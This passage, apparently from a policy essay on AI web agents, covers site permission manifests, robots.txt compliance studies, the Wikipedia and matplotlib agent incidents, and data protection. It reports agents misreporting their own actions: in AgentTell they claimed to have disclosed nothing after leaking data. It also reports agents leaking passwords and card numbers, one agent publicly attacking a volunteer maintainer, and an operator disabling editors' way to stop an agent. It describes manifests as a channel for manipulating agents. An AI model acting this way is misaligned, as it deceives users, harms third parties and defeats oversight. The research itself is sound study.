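| api | Programming interfaces that agents should use instead of the pages, if there are any |

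Each resource rule allows or forbids an action, such as reading, clicking or submitting a form, on a specified part of the page. The site owner can also attach conditions, such as a rate limit, permitted hours or confirmation by a person.

The rail company's file might look like this, in the format that the Lightweight Agent Standards Working Group's *agent-permissions.json* specifies:

```json
{
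  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"
  },
  "strict": true,
  "resource_rules": [
    {"verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "scroll_page", "selector": "*", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "set_input_value", "selector": "#search *", "allowed": true},
    {"verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#search", "allowed": true,
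     "modifiers": {"rate_limit": {"max_requests": 1, "window_seconds": 1}}},
    {"verb": "click_element", "selector": ".buy", "allowed": true,
     "modifiers": {"human_in_the_loop": true}}
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    {"directive": "MUST NOT",
     "description": "Reserve seats that the user does not intend to buy."}
  ]
}
```

Here "#search" is the label the site's code gives the search form, and ".buy" covers every "Buy" button. An agent may read any page, fill in the search form and submit it once a second. It may press "Buy" only after a person has confirmed.

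Because "strict" is true, the file forbids everything it does not list. If the owner left out the scrolling line, agents would not be allowed to scroll. The file has no rule for the "change seat" button, so the rebooking agent would have to leave that step to the passenger until the company added a rule allowing it.

Ordinary software can enforce the resource rules. When the model tries to press "Buy", the program that connects it to the browser looks up the rule, pauses and prompts the user, so the check works even if the model misinterprets the rule. The guidelines about broader behaviour are less dependable because the program can only add them to the model's instructions, which the model may not follow.

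The guidelines also give a dishonest site a new way to manipulate agents. For example, a travel site could write that agents MUST add insurance to every booking. Marro and colleagues advise operators to treat the manifest as untrusted text, like anything else on a page. A sensible operator would let a manifest restrict what its agent does on the site but not add to what the user asked for.

Two of the rules in the example protect the rail company less than they seem to. The rate limit applies to each running copy of an agent, so a thousand agents could each obey it and together submit a thousand searches a second. The company also cannot see whether a person confirmed a purchase, because the operator's software requests the confirmation.

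Nothing in the format forces an agent to comply. Marro and colleagues expect many operators to comply anyway, because sites would then have less reason to block their agents. They expect shops, booking sites and public services to gain the most from publishing a file. Sites that rely on advertising have less to gain. The working group still describes the format as a work in progress.

If agents did comply with manifests, platforms would have a weaker case for total bans. A platform that could ask for one search a second in a few lines of text could hardly argue that blocking every agent was its mildest option.

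### Cloudflare's five principles

A manifest contains one site's rules. In September 2025, Cloudflare proposed principles that AI bots would follow everywhere. As Romm and Hufnagel, in *To build a better Internet in the age of AI*, set them out:

1. Companies publish who operates each bot, how to recognise it and what it is for.
2. Bots identify themselves truthfully, eventually with cryptographic signatures.
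3. Each bot has a single purpose and declares it.
4. Bots respect site owners' preferences "where proportionate and technically feasible".
5. Bots do not flood sites with traffic or deceive them.

The fourth principle would presumably require an agent to follow a manifest as well as robots.txt. But Romm and Hufnagel wrote mainly about bots that collect content. The purposes they suggest are search, training, and supplying text to a model answering a question, and an agent that changes a seat fits none of these.

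The words "where proportionate" sensibly limit what a site can demand, but Romm and Hufnagel do not explain who decides what is proportionate. If the operator decides, it can excuse itself from any inconvenient rule, and if the site decides, it can still demand anything.

The ban on deception is clearer. It covers changing a bot's name or network to avoid detection, which Cloudflare had accused Perplexity of doing a month earlier. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it gains if sites sort bots by their behaviour, but that does not make the principle wrong.

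### Whether bots and agents comply

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested whether bots obeyed robots.txt on a busy website at Duke University in early 2025. The study used four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first restricted almost nothing, and the second asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third allowed most bots into only one section of the site, and the fourth barred most of them from the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight bots, mostly from search engines.

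Average compliance was 62% for the 30-second wait, 31% for the single-section rule and 26% for the full ban. Even the 62% overstates the rule's effect, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before the site asked them to. Browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use, obeyed the full ban only about 1% of the time. Some apparent violations may also have come from impostors using a well-known bot's name.

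OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when a user asks a question, obeyed the full ban every time but kept to the single permitted section only 13% of the time.

ChatGPT-User's behaviour seems to have changed since. Kim and colleagues listed it among the bots whose makers had promised to respect robots.txt. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues asked AI services about pages on websites the researchers controlled, and recorded every visit. They reported in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) that ChatGPT-User did not even request robots.txt. OpenAI says the rules in that file "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit.

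Anthropic's Claude-User had requested robots.txt in the hour before 99.9% of its page visits. xAI's fetcher presented itself as an ordinary browser and typically sent six requests for each question. Chen and colleagues could not trace any robots.txt requests to it. Their test sites allowed every bot, so the study shows which services check the rules but not whether they would obey a prohibition.

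They also tested whether the three services would wait before retrying a request. An overloaded server can return an error that specifies how long to wait, say ten seconds. None of the services followed this instruction. Anthropic's fetcher gave up, which at least put no further load on the server. OpenAI's gave up after one kind of error and retried too soon after another, while xAI's sent its usual burst of overlapping requests. These results are discouraging for the rate limits in a manifest, which require much the same restraint.

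These fetchers follow rules that engineers built into them. ScrapeBench instead tests whether AI models follow a site's rules when the choice is left to them. Imperial and colleagues gave six models a tool for fetching web pages and told each one to "scrape the landing page" of a site. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibited scraping in their terms or in robots.txt. A model counted as complying if it fetched nothing from such a site except the terms and robots.txt.

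The table shows how often each model complied, depending on what the instruction said about the rules. In a comparison group, people decided whether to press a button that would scrape a site.

| | Rules not mentioned | Links to the rules | Full text and a strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
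| GPT-5.2 | Near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | Near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | Not tested |

Looking up the rules did not make the models obey them. When GPT-5.2 received links, it opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83% of the time, but complied on only 14% of the sites. The models gave a reason for 535 of the sampled violations. In about 70% of these cases, the model had found no prohibition in robots.txt and ignored the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as allowing scraping.

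People obeyed the prohibitions far more often than the models in the first column, mostly because they were cautious about scraping in general. They also refused to scrape 38.9% of the sites that had no prohibition, so they barely distinguished between the two groups. Claude distinguished between them much better once it had the full text of the rules, even without a warning. It then held back on 83.6% of the sites that prohibited scraping and on only 8.2% of the others. Its near-perfect score in the last column is less impressive, because it also refused 98.5% of the time on sites that allowed scraping. The instruction to ignore the terms seems to have made it refuse regardless of what the terms said.

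ScrapeBench sets a strict standard, since asking an agent to read one page is hardly what most bans on scraping aim to prevent. The word "scrape" in the instruction also makes a harmless request sound like bulk collection. The models are now several releases old, and Imperial and colleagues tested them without the extra instructions and safeguards of a consumer product. The near-zero figures are therefore weak evidence that today's agents ignore rules that matter.

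The effect of the full text is more informative because it appeared in five of the six models. It suggests that an operator should have its software fetch a site's rules and give them to the model, rather than rely on the model to look for them. A manifest makes this easy because it is short and has a fixed format. Neither ScrapeBench nor the two studies of fetchers tested clicking or buying, so it is not known how well agents would follow a manifest's rules on purchases.

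### Loyalty to the user and the site's rules

Even an agent that fully understands a rule has a reason to break it if its user wants it to. *User Agents* (2026) is the nearest thing to an official account of such software's duties to its user. It covers browsers and AI systems that take actions on websites for a person. The Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards, published the note on 22 October without an endorsement from W3C or its members.

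The note describes three duties. Protection means keeping the user safe from the sites they visit and revealing no more about the user than they would want. Honesty means telling the user clearly what the software did, what sources it relied on and what happened as a result. Loyalty means putting the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including the software maker's.

The agent owes all three duties to the user and none to the site, but it can still be loyal when it follows a site rule that stands in its user's way. W3C explains this with the idea of a credible commitment, in which the user accepts a restriction because the site will not provide its service otherwise. Suppose the rail company admits agents only if a person confirms each purchase. An agent that insists on confirmation is then keeping an agreement its user made, even if the user has since grown tired of it. The restriction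 may cover only the use of that service, and the user must be free to stop using it.

W3C gives an example of how such bargains can go wrong. Around 2012, browser makers feared that film companies would keep their films off the web unless browsers made copying difficult, so they agreed to build in copy protection. Many people still think this was a mistake. Users had no direct say because the browser makers bargained for them. Agent operators would also be bargaining for their users, and an operator that wanted a good relationship with Amazon might accept terms that suited itself better than its users. W3C considers a commitment loyal only if the users' interests actually guided the decision, which is hard for an outsider to check.

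An agent should refuse a user's instruction if it is unlawful. When a lawful instruction conflicts with a site's rule, the decision is harder and should depend on whom the rule protects.

Suppose a passenger wants an agent to check fares ten times a second, but the site's manifest allows only one search a second. The agent should follow the limit, because it protects everyone else who uses the site and barely inconveniences the passenger. Pattison and colleagues' argument for delegation leads to the same answer, since they would hold an agent to every limit that binds its user.

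If the rail company's manifest forbids agents to tell users about cheaper coach services on the same route, the agent should ignore that rule. The rule restricts what the passenger may learn and choose elsewhere, so W3C would not call a commitment to follow it loyal. The company also has no more right to control the agent's advice than a shop has to control what a customer's friend says about its prices.

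The hardest case is a total ban on agents that a platform imposes only to protect its own assistant. If agents obeyed every such rule, a platform could get around the principle of proportional restriction with one sentence in its terms. Ad blockers would not exist if software always respected site owners' wishes. However, the model is a poor judge of which rules it should obey, as its misreadings of terms in ScrapeBench show, and the operator has money at stake.

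The best compromise is probably for the agent to follow the rule and tell its user why it stopped, so that the user can finish by hand, complain or use another site. If an operator believes that a class of rules is illegitimate, it should say publicly that it will disregard them, as OpenAI has done with robots.txt. Sites can then respond and courts can judge the policy, which they can't do if the operator quietly disguises its agent.

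Sometimes the user and the site both permit something that harms a third person. For example, the passenger who made the joint booking might tell the agent to take the colleague's window seat and give the colleague a middle one. The company lets whoever made a booking change it, and probably no law applies. W3C's duty of loyalty, read literally, puts the passenger ahead of the colleague. A decent human assistant would still ask whether the colleague had agreed, and an agent should too. But it need not worry about every small inconvenience to strangers, such as when it buys the last seat on a train.

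### The agent that edited Wikipedia

Agents have an especially strong duty to follow the rules of sites run by volunteers, because the people who clean up after an agent are unpaid. TomWikiAssist, the agent that Wikipedia banned in March 2026, is a test case.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, software that lets a model work without supervision. It wrote several articles, including a competent summary of Long Bets, although Wikipedia's rules already prohibited using AI to write articles from scratch. On 6 March, volunteers flagged the text as AI-generated, and the agent replied that it was an AI agent. It then added a notice to its user page taking responsibility for checking its facts and sources. But that responsibility is useful to the volunteers only if a person bears it.

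One editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, and another blocked the agent's account. Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit, what the account had been for. The agent answered and named the person it said was its operator. An editor posted the string again, but it no longer worked. The agent posted a complaint that editors had harassed it, and lost access to its talk page as well. An editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code between the two uses of the string.

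The agent broke the site's rule and took up volunteers' time with its complaint. If its operator had not agreed to be named, it also failed in the duty of protection that W3C says it should owe its user. The operator's apparent change to the code is more serious, because it disabled the editors' only way of stopping the agent themselves. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identifies the operator as a company's chief technology officer, so inexperience with software is an unlikely excuse.

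On 20 March, Wikipedia's English-language editors adopted a broader rule. It prohibits using language models to write or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Translation is another exception. German Wikipedia had voted for a broader AI ban in February, with nearly two-thirds in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

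Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the English rule, had both agents and people with chatbots in mind. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu told Adair. But the rule bans a kind of text rather than a kind of editor, so it would not cover an agent that only repaired broken links. Some editors argued that Wikipedia's older rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that the older rule was meant for fast, high-volume bots, whereas an agent can edit at a person's pace. A rate limit would not have caught TomWikiAssist, for example.

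### The agent that wrote code for matplotlib

A similar dispute had begun a month earlier at matplotlib, a free charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Its volunteers were receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they required that a human be involved in any new code and show that they understood the changes, as Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, explains in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

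In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make the library faster. According to Willison (2026), the change answered a request labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark easy tasks suited to newcomers. Shambaugh closed the submission. In response, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linked to it under the closed submission.

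The change may well have been a good one, but the rule should hold even when breaking it would help, because easy tasks are also meant to train newcomers. If agents do all of them, fewer newcomers will learn enough to become the next maintainers. An agent cannot learn this from the code, but it can read the project's contribution guide, and its operator could have required it to do so.

The blog post is harder to excuse. Shambaugh, a volunteer, had applied a published rule, and the agent responded by publicly attacking him by name. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment, according to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki. The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the post appeared.

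Matplotlib's existing rule already covered the case. Shambaugh wrote at the time that the policy would adapt as AI became more reliable. Later that month, developers of NuttX, an open-source operating system, began a vote on copying matplotlib's policy into their own guide.

Other projects have written rules specifically about agents. NumPy's *AI Policy* forbids agents from writing and submitting code on their own, and requires a person to check and submit it. Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* goes further and bans agents from taking any action in the project's online spaces without human approval, including posting automatic comments on other people's code.

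These rules are strict, but they would probably pass the test of proportional restriction. An agent can take minutes to write a plausible change that a volunteer needs an hour to review, and limiting the number of submissions would not improve their quality. Requiring a person to check the code first shifts some of the review work back to the side that benefits from submitting it.

A contributor could easily fake compliance with this requirement by having an agent answer the reviewers' questions too, so NumPy also tells contributors not to let AI speak for them in discussions. It allows AI for translation and grammar so that people who write poor English can still take part.

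## Data an agent sees or collects by the way

Incidental data is information that an agent sees or records although its task did not require it. Even an agent that obeys every rule of a site collects some, because websites put many things on one page and a screenshot copies them all. How much harm this does depends mostly on how far the information travels. People tend to say that an agent "accesses" data, but the word covers four separate steps:

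1. Seeing: the agent's software reads the page.
2. Sending: the page's content goes to the operator's servers.
3. Storing: the operator keeps a copy after the agent has moved on.
4. Reusing: somebody uses the copy for something other than the task.

An agent whose model ran on the user's own computer could stop after the first step. A hosted agent such as Muse takes the first two steps at once, because its browser runs on the operator's servers.

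### One screenshot of a booking page

Suppose the passenger asks an agent to move their seat, but not the colleague's, to an afternoon train. The agent opens the booking page and takes a screenshot.

| On the page | Does the task need it? | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| The booking number and the passenger's seat | Yes | Nobody |
| Afternoon trains, with free seats and fares | Yes | The rail company, if somebody collects them in bulk |
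| The colleague's name and seat | Yes, so that the agent moves the right seat | The colleague, if the operator keeps them |
| The colleague's phone number | No | The colleague |
| The passenger's other trips, one of them to a cancer clinic | No | The passenger |
| The last four digits of a payment card | Only if there is a fare difference to pay | The passenger |
| Special offers on other routes | No | The rail company |

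The agent may see more than the passenger does. For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in AI early in 2026. All seven read text that the user would have had to scroll to see. Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas also read elements that the page's code hid from view. Both could read a password that the page displayed as a row of dots, though Atlas did so only in its agent mode. So a passenger who checks the screen before starting the agent can't be sure what it will read.

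Most agents send what they see to a model on somebody else's servers. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, examined eight agents and found that seven could work only this way. The exception, Browser Use, let users run the model themselves.

In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), Vekaria, Canino and colleagues at the University of California, Davis and elsewhere installed ten popular AI assistants in Chrome, then recorded and examined everything the browser sent. They took each assistant to 20 sites, half of them behind a login, and asked it to summarise a page and answer a question about it.

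Several assistants sent the full page to their makers' servers, including medical records from a university health portal and students' grades. One of them, Merlin, also sent what the researchers had typed into forms, such as a social security number on the US tax authority's site, and passed users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that tracks visitors for website owners. None of the ten assistants monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking in the background. The tests are nearly two years old, and these assistants mainly summarise pages, but an agent that has to find and press the right button needs at least as much of the page as one that summarises it.

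The screenshot may then stay in several places. Nearly all the browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested saved conversations to the user's account. Four of the eight agents in the study by Ukani and colleagues kept cookies or other browsing data between tasks by default, and one of these, Director, did not disclose this to users or let them delete the data. Copies may also remain in the operator's logs and, if another company supplies the model, in that company's logs.

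Reuse ranges from remembering that the passenger prefers window seats to building a profile for advertising, training a model, or compiling the rail company's fares for a rival. Vekaria and colleagues tested whether assistants build profiles by revealing five facts about an invented user, a rich young man from southern California who liked horse riding. When they revealed the facts through searches, four assistants got all five right. However, two of the four had already got his age and interests right in a control run, before anyone had told them anything, so part of their score was luck.

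### The passenger, the colleague and the company

The passenger chose the agent, can read its terms and can usually delete the conversation. Whether to risk exposing their other trips is largely up to them, though few people realise that asking about one train may show the operator all the others.

The colleague has no such control. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its work on agents, the UK data protection regulator (ICO) uses the term "invisible processing" for cases where people do not know that an organisation is using their information and so cannot exercise their rights. The colleague can hardly ask Meta to delete a phone number without knowing that Meta has it. Bystanders need stricter default rules than users do, because nobody will ask them for their preferences.

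The rail company's interest is mostly commercial. It publishes fares for customers to read, and one more reader does it no harm, but an operator that saved the fares from a million customers' sessions would have a valuable database. The company may also sincerely care about its customers' privacy, or may use privacy as an excuse to protect its prices. If it still objects after the operator has removed every name, it is probably more concerned about the prices.

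These interests need different protections. Blacking out the phone number helps the colleague but does not protect the fares. A ban on reuse helps all three parties.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It protects the colleague's phone number but not the fares. To protect the fares, the company has to rely on its contract terms or, if somebody extracts a large part of its data, on the EU's separate database right.

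Sending, storing and reusing personal data all count as processing under the GDPR, and two of its principles matter most here. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for a specific, stated purpose and not to use it later in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. Data minimisation requires the organisation to process only the data it needs for the purpose.

AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's regulator, gives the example of an agent that must check whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, processing everyone's data. It could also ask the organiser about that one person, or use a cryptographic method that reveals nobody else's name. AEPD points out that a human assistant would face the same choice.

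The duty to follow these principles falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, such as rebooking a private trip, so the passenger does not have this duty despite having decided to send the agent. The passenger could lose the exemption by having the agent post the colleague's details on a public forum, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that publishing to the whole internet is not a household activity.

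The exemption does not cover the operator. According to its preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal processing. It remains unclear whether the operator is a controller or only a processor, which handles data on a controller's instructions and has fewer duties.

A 2019 ruling suggests deciding separately for each step whether an agent's operator is a controller or a processor. Fashion ID, a German clothes shop, had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook. The Court of Justice held that the shop was a controller, jointly with Facebook, for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, an operator might be only a processor while its model reads a screenshot to find the right button. If the operator then stores the screenshot to improve its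 product, it is a controller for that step because it has chosen the purpose itself.

If the trip is for work and the passenger's employer supplies the agent, the employer is the controller. If a company provides the whole agent as a service, AEPD would treat that company as the employer's processor. The employer would have to check where the screenshots go and how long the operator keeps them. A private passenger has no such duty, so the same screenshot gets more protection when the trip is for work.

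A controller also needs a legal basis for handling the colleague's data. The passenger cannot consent for the colleague, so the operator would probably have to rely on its legitimate interests. This requires that the processing is necessary and that the colleague's interests do not outweigh the operator's. Reading a name for two seconds to avoid moving the wrong seat should easily meet this test, but keeping the phone number for years to train a model is much harder to justify.

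Sensitive data is a more serious problem. The GDPR forbids processing data about health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other matters unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in one block and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A screenshot is such a block, so if the trip to the cancer clinic counts as health data, the entire image might need an exception. A 2019 ruling allowed search engines to act on complaints instead of checking every page in advance. Operators would no doubt cite it, but relying on complaints does little to protect a colleague who doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

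Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists advice on agents that four authorities published between November 2025 and March 2026, including Britain's ICO and Spain's AEPD. The advice leaves a large gap, because AEPD expressly excludes household use and ICO writes mainly for organisations. ICO does say that members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent themselves, so suppliers must make sure their systems suit their customers. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle how long a supplier such as Meta may keep a picture of somebody else's booking.

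### Collecting only what the task needs

The most reliable way to follow this rule is to show the agent only the data it needs. An interface limited to the passenger's own seat would do this, but where none exists, the operator has to filter the page.

*Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on the user's device and, before the agent sees a page, masks or removes everything except the buttons and text boxes the agent needs. The paper reports that, across 662 test cases, the filter cut the exposure score to about 10% of its level when the agent saw the full page. *CAPED* (2026), which deals with the same problem on phones, describes a similar tool called WebPII that blacks out personal details in screenshots of web pages in real time. *PrivWeb* (2025) adds controls that let users see and limit what the agent learns from a page.

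A filter has to keep the data the task needs, and it is often hard to tell in advance what that is. The agent may move the wrong seat if the colleague's name is blacked out, even though the name looks like an unnecessary detail. The filter also has to run in the right place, because on the operator's server, as with Muse, it can only limit what happens after the full page has arrived.

Some products collect less data. The Perplexity extension that Vekaria and colleagues tested sent only the page's address to Perplexity's server, which then fetched the page. The server was not logged in, so it could not see private pages. This protects privacy well, but an agent built this way could not open or change the booking. Another assistant, Wiseone, asked for permission on each new site, and an agent could do the same.

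Instructions are a weaker safeguard than filters. *GapLeak* (2026) reports that rules about which data an agent may use only partly reduce disclosure when the agent can reach more sensitive sources. An agent that lacks a piece of information may look for it in places it has no permission to search. An operator that does not want the agent to read the passenger's email during a rebooking should therefore disconnect the mailbox for that task, not just tell the model not to read it.

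Outsiders can check this rule fairly well for agents in the user's browser by recording the traffic, as the Davis researchers did, or by using test pages where they know what is private. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) provides screenshots from agents' tasks with the private areas marked, so a tester can count how many private areas a filter misses. A hosted agent sends no traffic from the user's computer, so only the operator, or an inspector with access to the operator's systems, can see what the agent collected.

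### Do agents need the context?

Operators can reply that an agent with more information does a better job. If it knows about the passenger's other trips, it can avoid booking a train that arrives too late for the next one. Some people the ICO consulted made this argument and added that agents learn from context. The ICO answers that organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

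In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 180 shopping tasks on Amazon and eBay, each with a mix of relevant and irrelevant facts about the user. In one example, an agent looking for glucose test strips needed to know that the user had diabetes but not that the user was divorced. Removing the irrelevant facts beforehand raised the agents' success by up to 17.9%, so extra context can distract an agent as well as put privacy at risk. However, the researchers already knew which facts were irrelevant, while a filter in a real product has to infer this and can be wrong.

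In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) gave agents 246 tasks on copies of a discussion forum, a shop and a site for software developers. Each task came with a chat, email or note containing private details the agent did not need, and the researchers counted how often the agent revealed any of them on the site. They then repeated the tasks with instructions and examples on protecting privacy, and found that these had a small drawback.

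| Model | Revealed private details | With privacy instructions | Completed the task | With privacy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46% | 18% | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 9% | 46% | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25% | 11% | 48% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 12% | 8% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 6% | 40% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% | 7% | 35% | 31% |

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with the instructions, mostly because they sometimes refused harmless requests. These models date from 2024 and failed most of the tasks with or without them, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The kind of task probably still matters, though, and agents that write for their users need closer attention than agents that press buttons. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved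 adding a product to a wish list.

The best answer to the objection is to let the agent start with the one booking and ask for the passenger's calendar only if it finds two possible trains. The passenger loses a few seconds, and the operator learns about the other trips only when they matter.

### Using the data only for the task

An agent can reveal to one site what it saw on another. Ukani and colleagues told each agent about an invented user, Sarah, for instance in an earlier conversation. They then asked the agent to find the cheapest shoes on a site that requested personal details. Some pages offered a discount for these details, and others hid the price until the visitor provided them. Claude Computer Use and Director gave the site details including Sarah's email address, password, age, race and sexual orientation, even when the price was already visible. Director also gave away her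 credit card number. Most of the other agents made up details such as "test@example.com" or reported that they could not see the price.

Browserbase, which makes Director, dismissed the researchers' report, while Anthropic asked for more information. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) uses a similar test on phones to check whether agents fill in optional fields, such as a date of birth placed between two required ones.

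An agent can also leak information without typing anything. An agent that has seen the trip to the clinic might filter a hotel site for rooms near the clinic, and the site can record the filter. In the shopping tests by Roh and colleagues, agents gave away irrelevant facts through clicks, scrolling and filters five times as often as through text. Telling the agents to be careful did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

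*AgentTell* (2026) measured this kind of leak between sites in 100 tasks. In 61.1% of sessions, the agents' actions on one site revealed private information from another, even though the user had told them not to disclose it. In about a third of those sessions, the agent then told the user that it had disclosed nothing. An operator therefore cannot rely on its agent's report to show that the rule was followed.

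A better method is to keep tasks separate. AEPD recommends dividing an agent's memory by purpose, case and user, so that the agent cannot access a password supplied for one purpose when another site requests one. The rebooking agent would then start the hotel search with only the information the passenger chose to carry over. Testers can check the separation by putting an invented phone number on a test booking page and seeing whether it appears in later tasks.

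The method works for the agent's actions but not for what the operator's staff do with stored copies, because no website can observe that. Only internal access records would show it, and someone independent would have to read them.

### Records and deletion

Operators store data for very different lengths of time. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent launched in January 2025 and since retired, could keep chats and screenshots for up to 90 days after the user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI said it needed the extra time to look for abuse. Later that year, Anthropic extended its storage period to five years for consumers who let it train on their conversations, and kept it at 30 days for the others. Under such terms, the user's settings also determine what happens to other people's data, such as a colleague's phone number that the agent saw during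 a task.

The strongest objection to early deletion is that somebody may need the records. If the agent cancels the colleague's seat by mistake, the passenger, the rail company and the operator all need to know what happened. Senator Warner's bill would require agents to keep records for this kind of reason. AEPD treats logs as both a safeguard and a risk, because they let people trace an agent's actions but can also amount to close surveillance of its users. The risk is greatest in a model that serves many different tasks, because its logs combine data from all of them. For such shared components, AEPD recommends a "no log" policy, under which the component records each request's origin and type but not its content. Each task then has its own records and deletion deadline.

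Operators can avoid much of the conflict by storing the agent's actions separately from the pages it saw. A log entry recording that the agent pressed "cancel" for the second seat of booking 48213 at 14:00 contains no name or phone number, but it is enough to show that the agent made the mistake. An investigator may still need the screenshot to see whether a confusing page or hidden instructions caused it.

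The operator could therefore keep the action log for a year or two and the screenshots for a much shorter time. The screenshots would be encrypted and accessible only after a complaint. The passenger and the colleague will discover a wrong seat by the day of travel, so the operator could delete the screenshots a couple of weeks after that. A complaint would pause deletion for that session only. An operator could also store the screenshots on the user's device, but the user could then delete evidence of their own misuse.

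A court order can override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September. This is a good reason to collect less data in the first place, because a court cannot order a company to preserve a screenshot it never stored.

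Deletion is also hard to verify from outside. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) describes a way to audit the long-term memory of five commercial agents through their ordinary web pages, using invented users. Such an audit can catch an agent that still remembers something it should have forgotten, but it cannot rule out that the operator still has a complete archive the agent cannot read. European data protection authorities have the power to inspect a company's systems. Elsewhere, independent auditors would need a similar right by contract or statute.

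### Keeping the data out of training

An operator has to apply a ban on training early. A stored screenshot is easy to delete, but once a model has learned from it, reliably removing its influence may require retraining the model. The operator should therefore label agent sessions as they come in and store them where the systems that assemble training data cannot read them.

Outsiders have only a weak test for compliance. They can put an invented sentence on a page, let an agent read it, and later ask the operator's next model to complete it. If the model succeeds and the sentence appeared nowhere else, the operator almost certainly trained on it. A failure proves little, because models memorise only a small part of their training data.

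Operators will object that agents improve by learning from real sessions, including failed ones. Agents could instead learn from realistic copies of websites filled with invented people, like those Zharmagambetov and colleagues used for testing. But copies will never include every odd booking page, so a total ban on learning from real sessions would slow progress somewhat. A reasonable exception would let the operator learn from the sequence of clicks in a failed session after removing the page's content. The agent could then learn that a certain button opens a second menu without learning anyone's phone number or the price of a ticket.

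### Pages that anyone can read

Anyone can open a public page, so there is little reason to restrict an agent from reading it, and usually little reason to restrict the agent from sending the contents to someone else. For example, if a user asks for a reliable plumber and the agent reads forty public reviews, the reviewers lose nothing.

Public visibility is a poor argument for storing and reusing data. The GDPR has no general exemption for personal data that is already public. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from public web pages and built a tool that identifies people by their faces. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The people pictured had not expected a company to combine their photographs into a search engine for faces. Similarly, ships may pass through straits but need permission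 to survey them on the way.

To choose a plumber, the agent needs the ratings and perhaps a few comments, and its operator can delete the reviewers' names when the task ends. The rules above protect people much less when the user asks for the personal data itself. If someone tells an agent to find everything public about a neighbour, the task requires the neighbour's address, job and old forum posts, so none of that data is incidental. Data minimisation hardly limits such a search, and a user who is just curious may well fall under the household exemption. The operator would need a separate rule about which searches on private people its agent will carry out.

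## How platforms detect agents that do not declare themselves

A rail company can enforce its rules on an agent only if it knows the agent is there. Agents can identify themselves by signing their requests, but few do so yet. When they don't, the company has to infer from indirect evidence whether a person or a program is using its site.

### From the address to the mouse

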